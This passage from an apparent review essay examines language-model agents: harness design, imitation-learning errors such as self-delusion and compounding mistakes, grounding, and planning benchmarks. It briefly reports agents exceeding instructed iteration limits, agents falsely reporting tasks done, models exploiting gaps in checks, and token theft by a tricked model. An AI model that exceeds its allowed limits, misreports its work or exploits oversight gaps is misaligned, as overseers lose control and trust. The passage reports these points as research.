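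Sensitivity to the interface also makes an agent's abilities harder to judge. A poor interface can make a model look incapable, and a small repair can then improve its performance sharply. Sainburg and Weinreb regard this as a safety problem, since anyone who evaluated the agent before the repair would have underestimated it.

Another liability is the limited bandwidth between the model and the harness. An animal's uncertainty, arousal and movement errors continuously affect its decisions, but in a language-model agent, the model and harness can exchange this kind of information only as words or tool arguments. A designer could add a field for the model to report its confidence, but would first have to know that confidence mattered. The model's written reasons pass through the same channel and may not describe the computation that produced the action.

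An agent that receives its observations as text probably loses more information in some environments than in others. A booking system already stores a reservation's fare, purchase time and status as short text, so an airline agent loses little. A robot hand that had to adjust its grip on a slipping cup from text descriptions alone would lose a great deal.

Weak calibration about consequences is the liability most relevant to whether reasoning about actions suffices for acting. A model trained on records of what other people did may describe a procedure fluently but have a poor idea of whether it will work with a particular tool, or how to recover if it doesn't. Learning to act by imitating recorded behaviour also has a known difficulty. A small mistake puts the learner in a situation the records rarely cover, where it is more likely to make another. Further training on the results of the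 model's own actions can reduce the problem.

Sainburg and Weinreb expect the split between a model and its harness to weaken as developers train models to complete long tasks with tools. A model rewarded for this can learn when to stop, what to note down and how to recover from errors, so the harness no longer needs a rule for each. The agent should then depend less on the details of its prompts. But people would have fewer places to inspect or block it, and the model might learn to exploit gaps in the remaining checks. Sainburg and Weinreb's argument is conceptual, supported by other people's findings, and they leave open whether external control limits how capable agents can become.

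### Do the designs assume that reasoning is enough?

Yao and colleagues introduced the ReAct loop because a model that only reasons "is not grounded in the external world" and cannot update what it knows. They did not assume that reasoning about actions is sufficient for acting, as critics sometimes say designers of language-model agents do. They also limited the number of steps and excluded dangerous actions, so the model could not edit Wikipedia or buy a real product.

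Their design still relied on the model's text for several functions. In the household game ALFWorld, the model kept track of completed parts of the task in its thoughts, while the harness stored the history but kept no separate record of the household. The harness passed on whatever command the model wrote, so the model learned that an action was impossible only by trying it. In the Wikipedia task, the run ended when the model issued the finish command, and nothing checked its answer against the passages it had read. In ALFWorld, by contrast, Yao's code used the game's own state to determine whether the model had succeeded.

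Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers to questions that combined several articles and classified 47% as reasoning errors. This category included runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The harness could not detect this repetition before the run reached its step limit.

Later harnesses check and restrict what the model does, which suggests that their developers did not expect correct reasoning to ensure correct action. Barbaste and colleagues describe a "stuck detector" in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, which looks for five patterns, such as the same action repeatedly producing the same error. Another harness, Hermes, can override a model's decision to stop. OpenAI's Codex combines written permission rules with a second model that reviews requests for approval, and it runs commands in a sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *The 2025 AI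 Agent Index* (2026), can only read files by default and needs the user's approval to edit them or run commands, although a user can turn on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) is more explicit about the builders' thinking. Its engineers write that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", which is almost the opposite of the charge. They also report that these assumptions go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The engineers therefore had the harness reset the context periodically. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and the resets were useless.

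A better model removed the need for that piece of software, as defenders of language models would predict. Other parts of the same design would still be needed however much the model improved. In an early version, the session log was stored in the same container as the harness and the working files, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic moved the log outside, so that a new copy of the harness can read it after a crash and continue from the last event. It also moved passwords and access tokens out of reach of the sandbox where Claude's code runs, because an attacker who tricked the model could otherwise obtain them. A more capable model makes this precaution more important, since it could do more with a stolen token.

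The connection between Claude and its tools in this system is about as narrow as Sainburg and Weinreb describe. The harness sends a tool's name and an input, and gets back a string. Anthropic treats this narrowness as a strength because the harness works the same way whether the tool is a container, a phone or a video-game emulator.

The charge is stronger when designers state a rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. CodeScribe enforced its limits in software, capping the number of iterations, checking for repeated tool calls and protecting certain files. The other system, built on Claude Code, had unrestricted access and received its rules as instructions. It often exceeded its limit of 30 iterations, once reaching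 67. The comparison covers only a few runs of each system, and the systems differed in other ways. For example, Claude Code used notes from an earlier session that helped it avoid unnecessary work. Still, a counter in the harness would have stopped the agent at 30 iterations regardless of how the model interpreted the instruction.

Designers appear to be learning to rely less on the prompt. Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight of the harnesses and found that rules of behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration settings. They also cite work by Lin and colleagues, who let software revise a coding harness and then tested the harness's components separately. The improvement came from tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between steps. Changes to the standing instructions alone did not produce it.

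Designs still rely on text for judging success more often than for any other function. OpenHands has an optional feature in which a second language model judges a finished run and either accepts it or tells the agent to continue. This is better than relying on the first model's own report, but a judge that reads only the agent's account can repeat its mistakes. In a post on harnesses for long-running work, an engineer at Anthropic found that models judge the output of models too generously, even when used as separate evaluators. But it was far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work. Zhu and Cai would also require comparing the observed state of the environment with the objective, which for a refund means reading the reservation and payment records.

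Mini-SWE-agent is the best evidence for the view that an agent needs very little besides the model. Its core is about 100 lines of code, which give the model one tool, the command line, keep the whole history in the prompt and stop at a limit on cost or steps. Its developers report that it solves at least 74% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, compared with 77.6% for OpenHands and 72.7% for Claude Code. These spring 2026 figures come from different models and dates, so we can't use them to rank the harnesses, but they show that a tiny harness can work well.

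This may be partly because a software project supplies much of what the harness leaves out. Files persist between steps, and the command line lets the model run tests and read the errors. An airline agent with a similarly bare harness could consult its booking records, but it would have no test suite to check whether it had applied the refund rules properly.

The size of other harnesses is weak evidence on either side. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites a study that classed about 1.6% of Claude Code's software as AI decision logic and the rest as operational harness. But most of the decisions happen in the model, which is not part of that software. Much of a large harness may also have nothing to do with completing tasks. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that user interfaces and other client software make up around three-fifths of the source code of OpenCode, another coding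 agent.

The charge is therefore wrong about what builders believe, but it is fairer as a criticism of default designs. Unless someone adds a check, the usual loop relies on the model's own text to determine the task's current state and whether it is complete.

### Agency as attribution, and explicit agents

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption behind all these arguments that agency is somewhere in the system. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings. It depends on the observer and is tied to who can be held accountable. In an experiment they cite, people talked to the same type of chatbot, and some regarded it as an agent while others did not. On their view, it makes no sense to say that a model has "increasing agency",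 and *Critique of Agent Model* is wrong to require agency to be internal to the system.

They also have the practical worry that if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for harm that the company could have prevented. When the agent in the refund case cancels a ticket that the rules don't allow it to cancel, saying "the agent made a mistake" leaves out the person who decided that the booking software would not enforce the rules.

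However, whether the customer got the money back does not depend on anyone's attribution of agency, and neither does the number of times a person had to supply a missing step. Autonomy, in the sense of sustained, self-correcting pursuit of a goal, can therefore still be measured even if Timaite and Castelle are right about the word "agency". Their argument bears more on responsibility than on whether a system can do the job.

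Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, also think that agency involves relations with others, but they want to build more of it into the software. They come from the research tradition that produced belief-desire-intention programs, and they propose to restore its explicit architectures. An agent would have stored beliefs, goals and commitments that a developer can inspect. It would communicate through messages with defined meanings, and norms would constrain its actions. Designers would start with a traditional agent and use a language model for particular parts, such as filling in the practical details of a complex action. The traditional agent would then check that the action had the expected result.

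They give several examples of what explicit structure would add. A language model asked to book travel to a conference may choose a return flight after the last session one time, and the next time choose one that leaves that morning because it is cheaper. If it can't get an appointment with the right person, it may book one with somebody else who is free. An agent with an explicit goal can work out when the goal can no longer be achieved and give up, instead of sending a traveller from Amsterdam to Paris by way of Rome.

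Messages between agents raise a similar problem. Someone who hopes to avoid a visitor might have their agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, because asking the visitor and explaining why would be awkward. Traditional agent languages have separate message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out, while ordinary language can leave unclear which is meant.

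Dignum and Dignum offer these as illustrations and report no experiment. They acknowledge that people had to add all of the older agents' knowledge by hand, which was those agents' main weakness. Their remedy also works best where someone can specify the expected result in advance. It is easy to write a check that a reservation is cancelled and a payment returned, but a check that a flight suits the traveller requires the same preferences that someone forgot to put in the prompt. Dignum and Dignum concede that traditional agents fail in this way too. In such cases they prefer an agent that stops and asks, because a wrong action may set off others that somebody later has to trace and undo.

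## The difference between predicting an action and choosing one

An agent's harness executes a language model's predictions as choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model that predicts an expert perfectly doesn't necessarily act as well as the expert. This is because an expert's action carries information about what the expert knew, which is missing from the model's imitation of it.

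### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

The model predicts as well as anyone could from these records. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right, because the expert would not have opened box 1 otherwise.

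Now suppose the model chooses the box. It samples from its own prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If the model then treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2. But the choice didn't depend on where the prize was, so the true chance is 1/2. The model takes its own action as evidence about the world, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

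Let Θ be the box that holds the prize and A the box that someone opens. In the records, Θ is a hidden common cause, or *confounder*, of the expert's choice and what the expert finds, so one can reason backwards from the expert's choice to the location of the prize. This inference fails when the model chooses, because Θ did not influence the model's choice.

The do-operator, a notation from the study of causation, marks the difference. P(prize | a) is the probability of a prize given that the expert opened box a. P(prize | do(a)) is the probability of a prize if someone opens box a for reasons unconnected with Θ. To calculate it, we remove the influence of Θ on A and leave everything else unchanged. Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm only if nobody is pushing the needle down.

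| After opening box 1 | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the prize is in box 1 | P(Θ=1 ∣ a) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1 | P(Θ=1 ∣ do(a)) = ½ |
| Chance of finding the prize | P(prize ∣ a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 | P(prize ∣ do(a)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½ |

In the upper left cell, each ½ is multiplied by the chance that the expert opens box 1, which is 1 if the prize is in box 1 and 0 if it is in box 2. The intervention removes these factors, so the probability remains at its original value of ½.

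More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. Suppose an assistant secretly puts the prize in whichever box the expert opens. The records would be the same, but P(prize | do(a)) would be 1, because opening a box would cause the prize to be there. To get the right answer, the model needs information about what causes what, or it needs to act and observe the results.

The delusion does no harm in a single round, since the model can't do better than guess, but it does harm when the model has to act again. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert knows the best machine but picks it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that didn't know the best machine then played 20 rounds. When it treated its own past choices as evidence, two of three runs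 settled on a bad machine, and one of these played it in 19 rounds. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic explains the result. If the expert plays machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one rival, rise sixfold (0.6/0.1). If it then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of three (0.25/0.75). So an imitator that counts its own choice as evidence doubles the odds on a machine each time it plays that machine and loses. If it instead treats the choice as an intervention, it updates only on the loss and soon tries another machine.

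### When the error disappears

The two calculations agree if the model can see what the expert saw, because once Θ is known, the choice of box adds no information about it. They also agree if no hidden factor influenced the expert. Ortega and colleagues accept that in many domains the observations may be informative enough to make the effect negligible.

Both cases can arise with an airline agent. Suppose a model learns from transcripts of human staff who could see the customer's booking, but the transcripts don't include the booking. In those transcripts, "your fare is refundable" is good evidence that the fare is refundable. If the model writes that sentence without looking anything up, the sentence is no evidence, but a model that treats it as a staff member's statement will go on to cancel the ticket. If the model queries the booking database first, the fare is in its context, which avoids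 the problem. Agents that read files and query databases are therefore often close to the favourable case, provided that they check the relevant information before committing to a statement or action.

However, the transcripts may not teach the model to check the fare, because staff who already have it on the screen leave no record of checking. Similarly, if the two-box game let players peek for a small fee, the expert would never pay it, and neither would a faithful imitator. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, describes the general result that when a teacher acts on information the student lacks, imitation averages over that information and can produce provably poor policies.

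One remedy is to train the model through what Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. The model learns from the expert's answer, but the episode continues from the model's own action. Because the model acted without knowing the hidden facts, its past actions carry no information about those facts, and it learns not to treat its actions as evidence of them.

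This requires an expert to be available during training. Recordings can't replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after a different action. Another recording may begin with that action, but it may come from a case with different hidden facts.

Training a model on its own actions can also make its expectations more accurate. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches always had the same settings, and the other five varied. A small neural network learned from recordings of experts who knew the full code, and it wrongly expected its own final moves to open the lock. The researchers then trained it further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. A measure of the difference between its predictions and the true chance of success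 fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still did not know the full code.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error in which the hidden fact is who is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. The recorded players choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond play two more, so most winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three, even though it would always play two more diamonds if it started with one.

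The model correctly predicts the recorded players, but that prediction is the wrong basis for its own choice. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles its odds of starting with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in finite games, repeated retraining of this kind leads to optimal play in the limit if the model initially gives every action some chance.

### Evidence from language models

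Two features of current agents might protect them from self-delusion. Their transcripts usually mark which text came from the model and which came from a user or tool, so a model could learn to treat the two kinds of text differently. Developers also train many models on the results of the models' own actions, often by reinforcement learning.

There is some evidence that models respond differently to their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers and those of four other models. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Entropy was clearly lower when the model read its own answers. The version trained only to predict text showed no such difference, and neither did models with around two billion parameters.

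This shows that further training can give a model some of the information it would need to treat its actions as interventions, but not that the model uses the information that way. A self-deluded model would also become more certain after reading its own statements, so low entropy fits either explanation. The experiments also used simple prompts, and Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know what happens when a model's own text alternates with large amounts of tool output, as it does in an agent.

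Some recent training methods deliberately recreate the expert with hidden knowledge. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model (the teacher) sees the correct solution or feedback, and another copy (the student) learns to match the teacher's output without seeing either. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that the student learns the teacher's certainty without having the teacher's evidence. On a tool-use test, one version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 97.1% to 99.6%, while about 68% of its answers were correct.

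But the original model's confidence already exceeded its accuracy by 32.4 percentage points, and the gap narrowed only slightly, to 32.0. Most of the overconfidence must therefore have come from somewhere else. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded, average confidence fell to 69.9%, within a percentage point of accuracy. *DOPD* (2026) reports a different problem with giving hidden information only to the teacher. The student improved modestly at first, but its performance declined later in training.

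Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work, and none of the later experiments directly tests whether a language-model agent treats its own unsupported statement as evidence. A direct test could put the same statement about a fare in the agent's own message in one run and in a tool's output in another, and compare how often the agent checks it. The mathematics of self-delusion is sound, but there is little evidence about how often self-delusion causes current agents to fail.

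### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Imitation can also go wrong when nothing is hidden. A model that learns to drive from dashboard video may learn to brake when the brake indicator is lit, although braking is what turns the light on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses this example of *causal confusion*. Even if a model has learned the right cues, one small mistake can lead to others by putting the model in situations the records don't cover.

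Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations that *the expert* reaches, and each of T steps costs between 0 and 1. Then

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + εT²

Now suppose the learner has the same error rate ε in the situations that *it* reaches itself. Then

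cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uεT

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound on extra cost is 10, and the second is 0.1 if u is 1. The first is a worst case, but the expected extra cost can reach about half of it if the learner never recovers from a mistake and every remaining step costs 1. The learner has about a 10% chance of making a mistake during the task, and on average about 50 steps remain when it does, so the expected extra cost is about 5. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem for which the exact formula gives about 4.7 mistakes with these numbers.

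They proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get the low error rate that the second bound assumes. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. DAgger resembles counterfactual teaching but has a different purpose. As Ortega and colleagues point out, its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, and would disappear if the predictions were exact. But self-delusion remains however good the predictions are.

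Growth with the square of T can be avoided under some assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners trained with the logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for training language models. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule. For a given number of demonstrations, the bound on how much worse the learner does than the expert then grows only in proportion to T, and live corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions. If the expert's behaviour is partly random, the bound can again grow with the square of T. Human writers and programmers rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so these assumptions are hard to rely on for language models.

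Tests of language-model agents show signs of the problem. *Align While Search* (2025) describes agents trained on expert searches of a simulated household, then tested in similar rooms with the objects in different places. In over half of the failures, the agent followed a search sequence like those in its training, apparently without adapting to what it observed.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for drift in coding agents. They ran two models trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on ten programming problems and compared their histories with Claude's at each turn. The difference dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the models' histories were worse, because a model that solved a problem in another sensible way would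 also drift from Claude.

Their training experiment is more informative. They let a 32-billion-parameter student start each task, handed the task to Claude at a random turn, and trained the student on Claude's part of the successful runs. The student solved 39.0% of the SWE-bench Verified problems when trained on 961 such runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations, compared with 36.0% when trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations.

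Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a model on its own actions can make it worse. Training the larger student only on its own successful runs severely reduced its performance, even after the researchers removed runs in which it repeated itself. A larger training mixture reached 40.0%, but adding the student's own part of the shared runs reduced the result to 31.8%, close to its starting 31.2%. An agent can pass the tests after making many poor decisions, and training it to imitate the whole run teaches it those decisions too.

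*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a student and a stronger model take turns at random, while the stronger model labels every situation. On the same benchmark, a student with four billion parameters solved 27.3% of the problems after this training, compared with 22.9% after ordinary imitation. A student with eight billion solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. As ordinary imitation continued, the smaller student's choices began to diverge again from the stronger model's in situations the student had reached itself. When it trained on the mixed runs, its choices stayed close to the stronger model's, as the theory predicts.

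Covering the situations the student itself got into was probably only part of the benefit. A related method, in which the student acted alone and the stronger model supplied corrections, scored only 23.4% with the smaller student and 26.2% with the larger one. Li and colleagues think that a weak student working alone often gets stuck early, so the stronger model ends up correcting runs that are already failing.

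These models are small and much weaker than the strongest coding agents, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. The results also come from coding, where an agent that edits the wrong file can usually restore it, so Ross and colleagues' u is often small. It is large when an airline agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, because even an expert who takes over at the next step can't get the customer's money back.

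## Knowing what actions are possible and what they will do

An airline agent has to work out what a command will do before issuing it, because some cancellations can't be undone. This takes three abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others. The agent has to *understand the words*, so that "cancel my flight" leads it to the cancellation command and not the one that changes dates. It has to *know the action's preconditions and effects*, for example that cancelling releases the seat and that only some fares qualify for a refund. It also has to *detect whether the action is feasible now*, which depends on the particular reservation. An action is *grounded* when the agent chooses it based on what the current environment permits and how that environment will respond.

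The booking software accepts cancellations that the rules forbid, so "feasible" needs a careful definition. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as feasible if it achieves the result the agent intends. The paper uses the psychologist James Gibson's term *affordance* for an action that the situation makes possible. If a robot's hand is next to a block, picking up the block is an affordance, because the pick-up routine will leave the block in the gripper. From across the room, the same routine would leave the gripper empty. By this definition, cancelling an uninsured economy ticket four days after booking is not an affordance for an agent that intends to obtain a refund, even though the software will accept the command.

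Robots must also identify objects, determine their positions and assess whether an interaction is feasible. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls these semantic, spatial and physical grounding. An airline agent can largely skip the first two, because the database already labels each reservation and stores it under a number.

### What text can teach

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders from patterns in the messages. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can no longer imitate the first islander, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

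The main reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that training text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so a model can learn about consequences by predicting the next word. For example, knowing how refunds work helps a model continue the sentence "She cancelled the uninsured ticket, and the airline". A current language model would probably give the islander reasonable advice about sharpening sticks.

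Much of this dispute doesn't matter for action. Training text may well teach a model what cancellations usually do, but it cannot teach the model whether a customer bought insurance last Tuesday, and understanding the word "insurance" better would not help. The agent has to observe that fact, for example by querying the booking database. The reply is also text, but the reservation itself determines what it contains, whereas the octopus had no such connection to the islands.

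### SayCan's product rule

When researchers first asked language models to plan for robots, the models often produced sensible plans that the robots couldn't carry out. For example, a model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner to clean up a spilled drink when the robot didn't have one.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced a system called SayCan, which limits the language model to choosing among skills that the robot has already learned. It scores each skill a, given an instruction i and the current state s, by multiplying two probabilities:

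score(a) = p(a is useful | i) × p(a succeeds | s)

The language model supplies the first probability, based on the likelihood it assigns to the skill's description as the next step of a plan. The second comes from a *value function*, which the developers trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the chance that a skill will succeed from the current state. If a failed skill makes no progress, multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that the skill will advance the task.

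Someone might say to a robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" when an apple is within its reach but no sponge is in view.

| Skill | Useful for the instruction | Succeeds from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The language model alone would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, while the value function alone would pick up the apple. The product of their scores is highest for looking for a sponge. Once the robot finds one, the system adds that step to the plan and scores every skill again. Picking up the sponge might now have a 0.9 chance of success, which would make it the best choice.

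The developers tested SayCan on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. In an early set of results, it chose a suitable sequence of skills for 70% of the tasks, and the robot completed 61%. On the 15 longest tasks, these figures fell to 47% and 33%. Removing the value functions, which provided information about feasibility, nearly halved performance even though the language model stayed the same. This supports the argument that reasoning about actions does not suffice for acting. But a better language model also improved the robot's performance, so knowledge from text was limiting it too.

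SayCan's method is hard to extend to an agent with thousands of possible commands, since each skill needs its own estimate of success. These estimates also depend on how success is defined. If a cancellation counted as successful whenever the software accepted the command, the value function would give cancelling the ineligible ticket a score close to 1.

Khetarpal and colleagues asked whether a language model could also judge which actions were feasible. In their simulation, a robot arm had to move three blocks close together, and the system searched for a plan by having a language model predict the result of each step. When the search considered every action, it found no successful plan within its limit of four simulations. When a language model first listed the feasible actions, the search needed 2.75 simulations on average. The arm then completed the task in five steps, compared with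 two steps when an ordinary program supplied a correct list.

The saving comes from searching fewer sequences. With 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps, there are 100,000 sequences (10<sup>5</sup>), but with 3 feasible actions there are only 243 (3<sup>5</sup>). If the list leaves out an action the task requires, the search cannot succeed. The experiment averaged results over only four runs. Its prompt also contained rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it, so the language model was applying preconditions that a person had written.

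### Planning when the rules are given

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, became the standard evidence that language models don't understand preconditions and effects. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. These problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, but the models of the time failed to solve most of them.

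In *ActionReasoningBench*, Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) tested the underlying knowledge more directly. They described a sequence of actions and asked separate yes-or-no questions about which actions were then possible and what effects an action would have. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. GPT-4o correctly answered 80% of the questions about possible actions after one action, but only 55% after ten or nineteen. Its accuracy on the questions about effects fell from 60% after one action to 54% after nineteen.

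These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with the best conventional planning programs on 360 new problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Its latest version includes models from 2026. The language models used no tools, and a separate program checked every step of their plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, while GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

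Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that a model could not rely on training text about trucks or blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. In its written reasoning, it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, which may have helped. But in the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems than before. GPT-5 depended more on the names and fell to 152.

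Conventional planners still outperform language models on some problems. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45, while the best conventional planner solved 34. Language models also use far more computing power, and they remain well behind when the plan has to be the shortest possible, a problem that *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines. But the models have a clear advantage on some large problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 hard Blocksworld problems in a set, while two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 within five minutes.

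PlanBench therefore no longer supports the claim that language models can't keep track of preconditions and effects. However, in all of these planning tests, the prompt lists every action's preconditions and effects and fully describes the starting state, so the model can deduce whether an action is feasible without looking anything up. An airline agent starts with the written rules and a customer's message, and has to find the facts that determine whether it can refund the ticket elsewhere.

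### Constraints the instruction leaves out

*GroundAct* tests whether agents can find such facts and act on them. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a 50 kg spool of cable and a coffee stain. It can lift the mug, but the spool is too heavy for it, and it needs a cloth to remove the stain. None of this is in the instruction. Stronger models fetch a cloth and get a second agent to help with the spool. Weaker ones try to lift the spool alone, try again after an explicit error message, and then report that the task is done.

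The environments consist of text, so failures can't be due to errors in visual perception. The software stores rooms, objects and agents as a graph, with properties such as weight and temperature, and the agent has to explore to find out what is there. What the agent can do depends on the tool it is holding. For example, it can clean only while holding a cloth. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the instruction names the objects to use, which solves part of the problem for the agent.

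Fifteen models attempted 2,800 test tasks in seven categories, with three runs each. The abstract reports 85–96% success when the instruction fully specifies the action and 29–53% when feasibility depends on something the instruction doesn't mention, but the contrast is less sharp in the full results.

| Category | Sample instruction | Ten leading models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
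| Direct command | Place cup 1 on table 1 | 85.2–96.6% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Explicit collaboration | Agents A and B, open the heavy cabinet together | 85.0–93.0% | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Tool use | Clean the table | 73.4–89.9% | 89.9% | 80.0% |
| Attribute reasoning | Move the heaviest cup | 41.9–77.8% | 55.7% | 77.8% |
| Implicit collaboration | Move the dining table to the storage room | 77.5–92.5% | 91.0% | 77.5% |
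| Compound reasoning | Clean the heaviest table | 54.1–79.4% | 79.4% | 69.2% |
| Compound collaboration | Cooperatively repair the television | 32.0–53.0% | 53.0% | 32.0% |

The range of 29–53% comes entirely from compound collaboration, the hardest category. The 29% belongs to Qwen2.5-72B, which is not among the ten leading models. Compound collaboration tasks combine finding tools, judging one's own limits and coordinating two agents, so the headline result is a comparison between the easiest category and one that is harder in several ways at once. When a task has a single unstated constraint, the best models' success rates fall much less. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded almost as often when it had to realise that a table was too heavy for one agent as when the instruction told two agents to cooperate.

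Comparing properties is a separate weakness. To move the heaviest cup, an agent has to find all the cups and compare their weights, and no model succeeded on such tasks more than 78% of the time. Scores on these tasks had almost no correlation with scores on tool use or implicit collaboration. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was worse at comparing properties than the related DeepSeek-V3 (41.9% against 56.3%), although it was much better at recognising when it needed a partner (84.5% against 63.0%).

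Giving the agent more information had mixed effects. When Qwen2.5-72B received a complete description of the environment, its success at tool use rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, since it no longer had to search for the cloth. But its success at implicit collaboration fell from 65.4% to 42.5%, probably because the table's weight was now harder to find among hundreds of irrelevant details. An airline that puts a customer's entire history into the prompt could have the same problem.

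In the fine-tuning experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned grounding unevenly by imitating 1,942 successful runs by a larger one. Its success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands and from 1.8% to 45.0% on tool use, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on implicit collaboration. The implicit collaboration result is weaker evidence about judging feasibility than it appears, because the small model had trouble collaborating even when instructed to, succeeding only 22.5% of the time. The larger model also had a full view of the environment when it produced the runs, so they probably contain few examples of an agent gathering information it lacked.

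### Looking before acting

If the missing fact is somewhere in the environment, one remedy is to make the agent look for it. *ACCORD* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items, so an agent that places the order without checking the cart buys those too.

The paper examined 30 failures in each environment. In some, the agent had never obtained the information it needed. In 20 of the ALFWorld failures and 10 of the AppWorld ones, the agent had already seen the information but acted against it. The information had often appeared many steps earlier, or in a long response with many irrelevant fields. An agent that looked up a fare early in a conversation could overlook it in the same way.

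ACCORD addresses both problems with a second agent that intervenes whenever the main agent proposes a *write*, meaning an action that changes the environment. In AppWorld, the software identifies writes automatically from the type of web request. The checking agent then

1. pauses the action and searches the record of the run for relevant facts,
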